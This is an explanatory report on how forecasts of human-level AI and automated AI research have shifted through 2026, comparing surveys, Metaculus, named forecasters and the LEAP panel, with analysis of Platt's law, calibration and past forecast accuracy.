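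Three months later, the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mostly to faster growth in the time horizon. METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend, and the newest models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

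In the table of extrapolated dates above, Kokotajlo's two changes move the forecast from October 2031 to October 2029. The faster doubling time accounts for 18 of those 24 months. His actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both medians are earlier than the corresponding dates in the table, which assumes a steady trend, because his model also lets progress accelerate. The update also mentions other evidence, such as the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

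### From time horizons to measured speed-ups

By August 2026, the same forecasters had lost some confidence in the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they call its weaknesses "huge" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

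Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. The required uplift is easier to estimate than a required horizon, but today's uplift is not. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 moves the arrival to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

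Extrapolating from time horizons, uplift and company revenue produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all of the methods. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own inputs.

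The August forecasts now describe what would happen if AI companies went as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow them down. Previously, the forecasters' supporting documents implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed none. A law or a voluntary pause could therefore delay the milestones without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

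The largest revision came in November 2026, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They concluded that it was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly thanks to its own AI. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

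A superhuman AI researcher is neither an automated coder nor AGI, so the 2027 date does not belong in either series in the table. But the reason for the revision is relevant to both. In December 2025, they moved their model's dates later, partly because they expected AI to speed up research only modestly before it could automate coding. METR's estimate, if correct, contradicts that assumption.

Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR depends on the company for access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little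 below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

A more basic objection is that METR based its estimate on scores on well-specified tests, which may not reflect how AI performs at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measurements with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his findings do not directly refute a report about that company. But they show why forecasters should not assume that a one-year horizon on METR's tasks means a one-year horizon at work.

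### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, and has explained his revisions in unusual detail. Early in 2025, he thought companies might make very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. He thought 50% horizons could plausibly reach eight hours by the summer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, reports that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run rate of 210 days, but without any very large jump.

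In the post, also published by Redwood Research, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the 80% horizon to double around every 170 days and reach one month in four years, or about August 2029. He allowed roughly two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and another three to eighteen months for the rest of AI research. These estimates add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his near-even odds for 2033.

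Full automation by 2029 would have required much faster progress, with AI reaching the one-month horizon by about the start of 2028 and completing the remaining steps in less than a year. Greenblatt thought it only 25% likely that AI would reach that horizon in time, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. One reader suggested that he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. But Greenblatt was also responding to eight months in which no company had produced the jump he had thought possible.

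Greenblatt's disagreement with Kokotajlo was based on two judgements, and METR's data were consistent with both views. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that superexponential growth would double the average pace before the one-month horizon, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also expected a longer delay between good results on month-long benchmark tasks and the automation of research engineering.

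Early in 2026, Greenblatt reversed his first revision. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, almost double his previous figure. Two new coding models had exceeded his expectations, and their successors did so again within months. He had also given AI large software projects with an hour or two of written guidance, and it completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work.

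This worked because the AI could write its own tests and correct the software until it passed them. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on such easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that it was about twenty times as long. Little AI research is so easy to check. When he asked the AI to improve something that experts had already optimised, it made a few days' to just over a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. He thought this kind of judgement was improving more slowly than other skills.

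A reader commenting on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that the METR trend could not explain the size of Greenblatt's revision. With a doubling time of 125 days, AI would reach the one-month horizon in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast after GPT-5. But his median for full automation had moved about two years earlier, to around early 2031. Greenblatt replied that he also expected more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Most of his revision therefore came from his judgement about departures from the trend. He calls his numbers unstable, and he may still have underestimated the pace of progress. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

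### What company leaders have said

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates, usually for milestones they defined themselves. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", its chief executive Dario Amodei's term for AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wanted it to be more precise and to include intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

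Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail completely. This goal is not a median forecast, because Altman gave no probability and a company can sensibly aim for a date it expects to miss.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He defines this as a leading model that can train its own successor without human help. He argues that most progress in AI comes from routine engineering, which AI can increasingly do by itself, so automating research does not require AI to make creative leaps. His probability is about twice Greenblatt's for a similar milestone by the same date, though Greenblatt had looked at much the same public evidence.

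*2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai reportedly told investors that he expected RSI to speed up Google's work over the next twelve months. Neither statement implies a date for AGI, since AI can speed up research for years without replacing the researchers.

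Predicting an early date can help a company attract investors and staff, and Pichai was speaking on an earnings call. But commercial interest does not explain everything insiders say. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, warned in November 2026 of a possible catastrophe within months and called for a pause. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for ways to manage the pace of development. These people may be wrong or influence one another, but they are not obviously promoting their companies.

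Insiders also see models before the public does, so AI Futures Project gives their forecasts a little weight. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. This argument is sound but limited, because finding some optimists among thousands of employees is much weaker evidence than unanimous pessimism would be.

### The LEAP panel

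The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys many more people: AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

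The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

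News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Year | Probability if most panellists agree before 2100 | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters' moves later in the same way, because they give only a 40% chance by 2047. (These dates are approximate, since each published figure is a median of many people's answers and no single person need hold all of them.)

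The LEAP question can be criticised for asking panellists to predict one another's opinions. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks her more sceptical colleagues won't accept that it exists until 2050, should answer 2050. Results from the institute's 2022 tournament suggest how much this could matter. Superforecasters' forecast for a system that could pass four difficult tests was 2060, but their answers about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists imply a median in the late 2070s. The two questions left different things undefined, so a delay in recognising AGI explains only part of that gap.

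The institute partly guards against this by giving panellists a written definition, so they are supposed to vote on whether a system meets it, not on their own idea of "AGI". A vote also avoids the problem with Metaculus's questions, which may stay open because nobody has trained a capable system to assemble a model Ferrari. But no benchmark compares AI with the top tenth of professionals in every office job, so panellists could accept the definition and still disagree for years about whether a system met it. A footnote in the institute's summary also describes AGI as exceeding "top human performance", which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

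Another answer from the same survey suggests that the AGI question does produce late dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the "technology of the millennium", a category that includes agriculture. Yet the table above implies only about a 20% chance that most of them will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, and AI might transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. Still, many panellists seem to expect AI to have enormous effects before most of them agree that AGI exists.

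### Why a later survey can give a later date

The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sixteen months later, after rapid progress in AI, the LEAP experts' median was 2050, or around 2057 without the condition. The LEAP median should have been earlier, because its milestone appears easier to reach. It excludes physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and lets it cost several times as much as a human worker.

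The requirement that a majority agree, however, makes the forecast later. The word "occupation" does too, judging by AI Impacts' 2024 median of 2098 for automating every occupation. The LEAP question asks about tasks within every occupation across all sectors, and its median falls between AI Impacts' two medians. LEAP also requires a product that customers can buy, whereas AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible.

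AI Impacts invites only researchers who have published at AI venues, while LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles outside the laboratory. LEAP's experts also expected AI progress to slow sharply. Their median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which means only 1.2 more doublings over at least three years. Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months would put eight hours in early 2027.

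None of this shows that experts moved their dates later between 2024 and 2026, because no group answered both questions. The best evidence of the direction comes from 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated how important AI was likely to be in 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes were small, and nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

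## How far the medians moved, and why

Most timeline forecasts, like the AI Impacts and LEAP surveys, are hard to compare with each other because different people answered different questions. The table below has a separate row for each question. Where the last column is "yes", the figures within a row show how a forecast moved. Differences between rows also reflect which milestone was used and who was asked.

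| Group | What has to arrive | Date of forecast | Median year | Distance in years | Comparable within the row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2013 | 2040 | 27 | One forecast |
| AI Impacts surveys | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2061, 2060, 2047, 2042 | 45, 38, 24, 18 | Yes |
| AI Impacts surveys | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2138, 2164, 2116, 2098 | 122, 142, 93, 74 | Yes |
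| Zhang and colleagues, panel | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2016, 2019 | 2062, 2076 | 46, 57 | Yes, the same 49 people |
| Walsh, AI authors | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2017 | 2061 | 44 | One forecast |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of paid tasks | 2018 | 2068 | 50 | One forecast |
| Zhang and colleagues, main sample | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2019 | 2060 | 41 | One forecast |
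| Biological anchors model and successors | Transformative AI | 2020, 2023, 2025 | 2052, 2043, 2030 | 32, 20, 5 | Partly, as the model changed |
| Cotra, personal forecast | Transformative AI | 2020, 2022 | 2050, 2040 | 30, 18 | Partly, as she lowered the bar |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Early 2020, about early 2022, mid-2023, August 2025, June 2026, October 2026 | 2050 or 2055, 2042, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2027 | 30 or 35, 21, 2.5, 1.7, 2, 0.9 | Yes |
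| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2020, about early 2022, mid-2023, February 2025, October 2025, October 2026 | 2070, 2057, 2031, 2030, 2033, 2030 | 50, 35, 8, 5, 8, 4 | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | One system that passes four hard tests | October 2022 | 2060 | 38 | One forecast |
| Samotsvety | Expert-level adversarial Turing test | January 2023 | 2041 | 18 | One forecast |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2018, early 2020, 2021, 2022, April 2025, January 2026, April 2026 | 2070, 2050, 2029, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2029 | 52, 30, 8, 5, 3, 5, 3 | Mostly; the first two are inferred |
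| Lifland | AGI | 2021, 2022, January 2024, April 2025, January 2026, April 2026 | 2060, 2050, 2038, 2031, 2035, 2033 | 39, 28, 14, 6, 9, 7 | Yes |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | August 2025, early 2026 | 2033, 2031 | 8, 5 | Yes |
| LEAP experts | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the human cost | Spring 2026 | 2050 if this century, otherwise about 2057 | 24 or 31 | One forecast |

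Surveyed researchers gave a median of 2040 in 2013 and 2042 in December 2024, but for different milestones. Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey asked about machines that can do most professions passably, and the 2024 survey asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts kept its wording from 2016 to 2024, and its median moved 19 years earlier. Its 2024 respondents would presumably have put Müller and Bostrom's easier milestone well before 2042, but nobody asked them. Walsh's survey, the last in the table to use that definition, gave 2061.

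80,000 Hours says that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, but it gives only one forecast for one of the five groups, the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament, so its figures can't show a change for that group. Some dates can't go in the table because the event they refer to is undefined. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but never defines AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

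The distance to a forecast date also shrinks as time passes, even when nobody changes their mind. Portfolio describes the AI Impacts series as a fall from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are the passage of time and 19 are revision, almost all of it after summer 2022.

### Platt's law

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is an old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, but admitted that, as Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

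Yudkowsky turned the remark into a general law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and used it to argue against Cotra's 2020 report, whose median was about thirty years away. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier forecasts did little to undermine it.

Well-known forecasts fit the law only loosely. According to Astral Codex Ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec put human-level AI 22 years away in 1988, and Kurzweil did the same in 2001. Matthew Barnett fitted a regression line to AI Impacts' collection of past predictions and found that it matched the law poorly. The match improved when he dropped every prediction of a date after 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary. The median prediction was then 25 years away.

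The table doesn't support the number thirty either. Excluding the question about occupations, 13 of its rows begin in 2022 or earlier, and their first distances range from 27 to 52 years, with a median of 41.

Platt's law also implies that the median year should move one year later every year. Even before ChatGPT existed, AI Impacts' respondents didn't fit this pattern, since their date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Their dates for narrower tasks came closer. Alexander compared 32 milestones and found that the median one had moved three years later in those six years, half the shift the law implies. He suspects that people choose a number of years to convey how hard a problem seems, so they might say "six years" for a hard but feasible problem in either 2016 or 2022.

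Since 2022, forecasters who answered the same question repeatedly have mostly ended up with medians much less than thirty years away. The LEAP experts are the exception among recent groups, with a median about 31 years away, counting their 20% chance of no AGI this century.

### When a fixed distance is correct

A forecaster can be right to say for decades that human-level AI is thirty years away. Suppose it depends on a discovery that has a 2.3% chance of happening each year. The probability that nobody has made the discovery after n years is 0.977ⁿ, which falls to one half after 29.8 years. A forecaster who knows this should say "thirty years" in 2012, and again in 2022 if the discovery still hasn't happened. Her median year then moves from 2042 to 2052 without any mistake on her part.

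Real forecasters don't know the yearly chance of success, so each year of failure should slightly lower their estimate of it. Davidson's semi-informative priors model works this way. It treats every calendar year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, as Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains. According to Open Philanthropy, one of its inputs sets how quickly the forecaster revises her initial estimate as evidence comes in.

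Laplace's rule puts the median wait for AI at one year more than the time already spent trying. Counting from 1956, that wait was 57 years in 2012 and 67 in 2022, so the median year moves two years later for every year that passes without success. A forecaster who expects AI when computers reach a known level of power would instead keep roughly the same date, and her wait would shrink by about a year each year.

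Since 2022, the medians have come closer by more than a fixed date or a constant yearly chance can explain. The AI Impacts median for every task went from 38 years away to 18 in about two and a half years, and the Metaculus median for general AI went from 35 years away to four in about four and a half. If the predicted dates had stayed fixed, each distance would have shrunk only by the time that passed. If each distance came from a constant yearly chance, that chance would have risen from 1.8% to 3.8% among the researchers and from 2% to about 16% on Metaculus. The forecasters must have changed their views, or the group of forecasters must have changed.

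### Which forecasts should not drift

A well-calibrated forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, shouldn't drift predictably. If she says 40% today but is certain she'll say 50% next year, she already has reason to say 50%. Her current figure should equal the average of the figures she might give later, weighted by how likely she is to give each one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, which *Threshold Martingale* (2021) defines as a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its most recent value.

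The rule applies to the average change, and the most likely change can still have a predictable direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis 2023) gives the example of an event that could happen at any time before a deadline. In the constant-chance example, the probability of discovery within thirty years is 50.2%. There is a 97.7% chance that nothing happens in the first year and the forecaster lowers her figure to 49.1%, and a 2.3% chance that the discovery happens and her figure rises to 100%. The average is still 50.2%, although her figure will almost always fall.

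Lewis finds a similar asymmetry without any deadline effect. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance thinks future evidence will probably favour it. Her estimate might have a two-thirds chance of rising to 84% and a one-third chance of falling to 72%, which averages 80%. She should therefore expect a series of small rises. For an event she considers unlikely, she should expect small falls and an occasional large rise.

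The median year doesn't follow this rule. In the constant-chance example, it moves a year later every year until the discovery is made. In other cases, it can predictably tend to move earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI in 2035, and a 55% chance that they will fail and it will arrive in 2100. If she expects to learn next year whether the methods work, her median will either stay at 2100 or move to 2035, so on average it will move about 29 years earlier. Her probability of arrival by 2035 will become either 100% or 0%, but on average it will still be 45%.

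A modest change in probability can therefore cause a large fall in a median. A forecaster in this position who raised her probability on current methods from 45% to 55% would bring her median forward by 65 years.

### Signs of underreaction

Yudkowsky believes that most people revise their forecasts too slowly. In a post that Lewis quotes, he describes watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that estimates like Cotra's are predictably too high. They start from the most efficient known way to build a mind, and researchers find more efficient methods more often than they forget them, so the estimates should tend to fall. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but she underestimated that input more than any other.

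Movement in one direction isn't enough to prove him right. Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI risk, calls it a common misconception that the direction of updates should never be predictable. But there is a limit to how likely a forecaster can consistently think a large rise is. In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and in 2022 she raised that to 35%. In 2020, she could not consistently have thought a rise to 35% was more than 43% likely, because 43% of 35% is about 15%, which was her whole estimate.

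The biological anchors model gave about an 8% chance by 2030, and the 2025 rerun of its successor gave 50%. Someone who believed the original model should have seen at most a 16% chance (8 divided by 50) of their forecast later rising to 50%. A change this large is surprising, but even a good forecaster will sometimes have to make one.

Lewis says that a fair test of whether forecasters react too slowly needs many resolved questions. If they do, their first forecasts may be well calibrated, but later forecasts on the same questions will become steadily more underconfident. Nobody can run this test on forecasts of human-level AI. Counting the groups whose medians moved to earlier dates is a poor substitute, because most of them were reacting to the same few events.

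If some forecasters gave early dates and others later moved towards them, that also doesn't show that the early forecasters were more accurate. Lewis imagines ten events to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% and a rival forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the ten happen, so the crowd appears to move towards the rival nine times. But the rival scores worse overall, because it loses more on the tenth event than it gains on the other nine.

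*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) explains why its author's forecasts lagged behind AI progress. In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge at the time. He also admits to a mistake about benchmark scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the curve that scores tend to follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

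In November 2026, TheZvi complained that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic were correcting an earlier failure to update, and he asked what they had expected METR to find. His criticism is fair to anyone who had expected the report to confirm Anthropic's account of its own pace, since expected news should change a forecast very little. It is less fair to people who had doubted the company and were waiting for an outside check.

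The moves to later dates are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally underreact. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates later during 2021, despite encouraging research results. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Metaculus's forecasters on general AI all moved theirs later. The risk specialist Malcolm Murray said that many others had done the same because they had realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. He also expected real-world inertia to delay large social changes.

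By October 2026, all four except Lifland had reversed most or all of those moves. Lifland's April median was still two years later than it had been a year before. People who only ever react too slowly would not have moved their medians later and then back again within about a year. The reversals look more like overreaction to a few months of news, which Lewis guesses is the more common fault among weaker forecasters.

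Even large swings in a forecast can be reasonable. Greenblatt, for example, gave full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 a 25% chance early in 2025, 15% that August, and just under 30% early in 2026. By a standard check, if a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the question resolves, which is 0.19 for a 25% start. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to about 0.03, a sixth of that total, after roughly a quarter of the time. He had therefore moved less than the average for a calibrated forecaster who learns at a steady rate.

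Underreaction is therefore most plausible for the published researchers, whose median barely moved for six years and then moved sharply. The evidence is mixed for the specialists, who revise their forecasts several times a year.

### Five explanations and their timing

No single cause fits every move, because the groups moved at different times.

| | 2020 and 2021 | 2022, before ChatGPT | ChatGPT to January 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
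|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, every task | No survey | One year earlier than in 2016 | 13 years earlier | No survey | No survey |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Earlier after GPT-3, then later | Much earlier | Little change | Slightly later from August | Later until July, then earlier |
| Superforecasters | No forecast | 2060 in October | Mostly unchanged in May 2023 | No forecast | Different question |
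| Lifland, AGI | 2060 in 2021 | Ten years earlier | 12 years earlier | One year earlier, then four later | 1.5 years earlier by April |

**Results that confirmed scaling** fit the movement on Metaculus best. Forecasts there changed sharply around the time of the PaLM and Gato papers, and several forecasters gave those papers as their reason. But AI Impacts surveyed researchers in summer 2022, after both papers had appeared, and their median date for AI that could do every task was 2060. Researchers were better placed than almost anyone to understand the papers, so the results alone can't have been decisive. The superforecasters had until October to consider the same results and still gave 2060. These results also can't explain why the Metaculus median moved to a later date in 2021.

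**Public products** better explain the change in researchers' forecasts. Their median fell by 13 years between the surveys before and after ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours concludes that they were as surprised as everyone else. Someone who had followed the research could have learned little from ChatGPT about how language models work, but using it may have persuaded researchers to take seriously what they had only read about. Samotsvety's members said that using new systems had this effect on them. The two surveys were 14 months apart and GPT-4 also came out between them, so they can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. Products did not persuade everyone, since most of the superforecasters asked again after GPT-4 kept their forecasts.

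**Corrected model inputs** are the easiest cause to trace, because each revision of the biological anchors model came from a stated change to the calculation. They explain changes only for people who forecast with models, and they can also make a forecast later, as the AI Futures Project's new model did in December 2025. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would protect forecasters from "the shifting tides of year-to-year news", and was disappointed when Cotra moved her date about as much as other people had moved their guesses.

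**Less demanding definitions** explain much of Cotra's 2022 revision, and were her first reason for it. They may also explain much of Samotsvety's shift between September 2022 and January 2023. They can't directly explain the shifts in the surveys or on Metaculus, which kept their definitions, though respondents may have come to read the same words differently. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, told The Guardian that "AGI" made sense as a distant goal when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general.

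In his 2026 revision, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, but the job it had to do stayed the same. AI Futures Project had changed an input to the forecast, and better data could show that change to be wrong.

Changes in who answers probably account for part of Metaculus's move to later dates in 2025, when many new forecasters joined. They explain little of the 13-year move in the researchers' median, since adding new venues barely changed it. Specialists have strongly influenced one another, which helped to move Lifland's median earlier and Kokotajlo's later. The two medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025.

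Some of the convergence between Lifland and Kokotajlo must come from evidence they both saw. But the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament also shared evidence and argued for months, and their forecasts remained far apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo had chosen to work together, which may have made each more willing to trust the other's judgement. Their agreement should therefore count as weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had never met.

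## How accurate these groups have been so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI to everyone's satisfaction, because most of the median years forecast for it are still in the future. But the same kinds of forecasters have also predicted things that people can already check, such as benchmark scores, progress on narrower tasks and company revenue.

### The 32 milestones

Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones as well as HLMI. In 2023, Alexander graded the median answers from 2016 and 2022, with three judges helping him decide which milestones AI had reached. By his count, the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Their only bad miss was the video game *Angry Birds*, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then, but it had not.

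The forecasts look a little less accurate when judged by the dates in Alexander's table. Eight were too early: AI reached three milestones up to a year after their median dates, and had not reached five others whose dates had passed.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, and the respondents' median date was too late for all nine. They had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three had already happened before the survey began. One of these was playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which AI did in 2019 and respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within months, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

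The nine-to-nothing score is partly due to when Alexander graded the forecasts. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 no forecast could yet have turned out too early. The 10% dates are better evidence. If respondents were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should arrive before their 10% dates, and eight already had. However, a single product accounted for most of those eight, so they were closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

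Many of the answers were also round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. This fits Alexander's suspicion that people choose a number of years rather than a particular date. A group that often answers "ten years" will look accurate if many advances arrive somewhat sooner, as they did after 2016. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did.

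The clearest results since his grading are in mathematics, and there the 2022 respondents did better than those of 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove new theorems as hard as those in top journals | 2066 | 2037 |

In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and several got perfect scores in July 2026. Such systems would probably also do very well on the Putnam. Cotra reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in recent months, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof-checking software.

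Whether AI has met the theorem milestone is still debatable. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper that year fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August she thought AI had done this "in spirit", but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. As Alexander words it, the survey's milestone requires only the proof. If the recent results count, the date forecast in 2016 was 40 years too late and the date forecast in 2022 was 11 years too late.

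Nine of the milestones that Alexander marked as open had a median date of 2026 in the 2016 survey. They include assembling any Lego set, beating the best humans in a 5 km race and composing a Top 40 song. Grading the list again at the end of 2026 would therefore test the survey much more fairly than grading it in 2023 did.

### Tournament forecasters

From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. Steinhardt himself and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress most. Machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating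 progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar difference in its 2022 tournament. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (counting each part of a question separately). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
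| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

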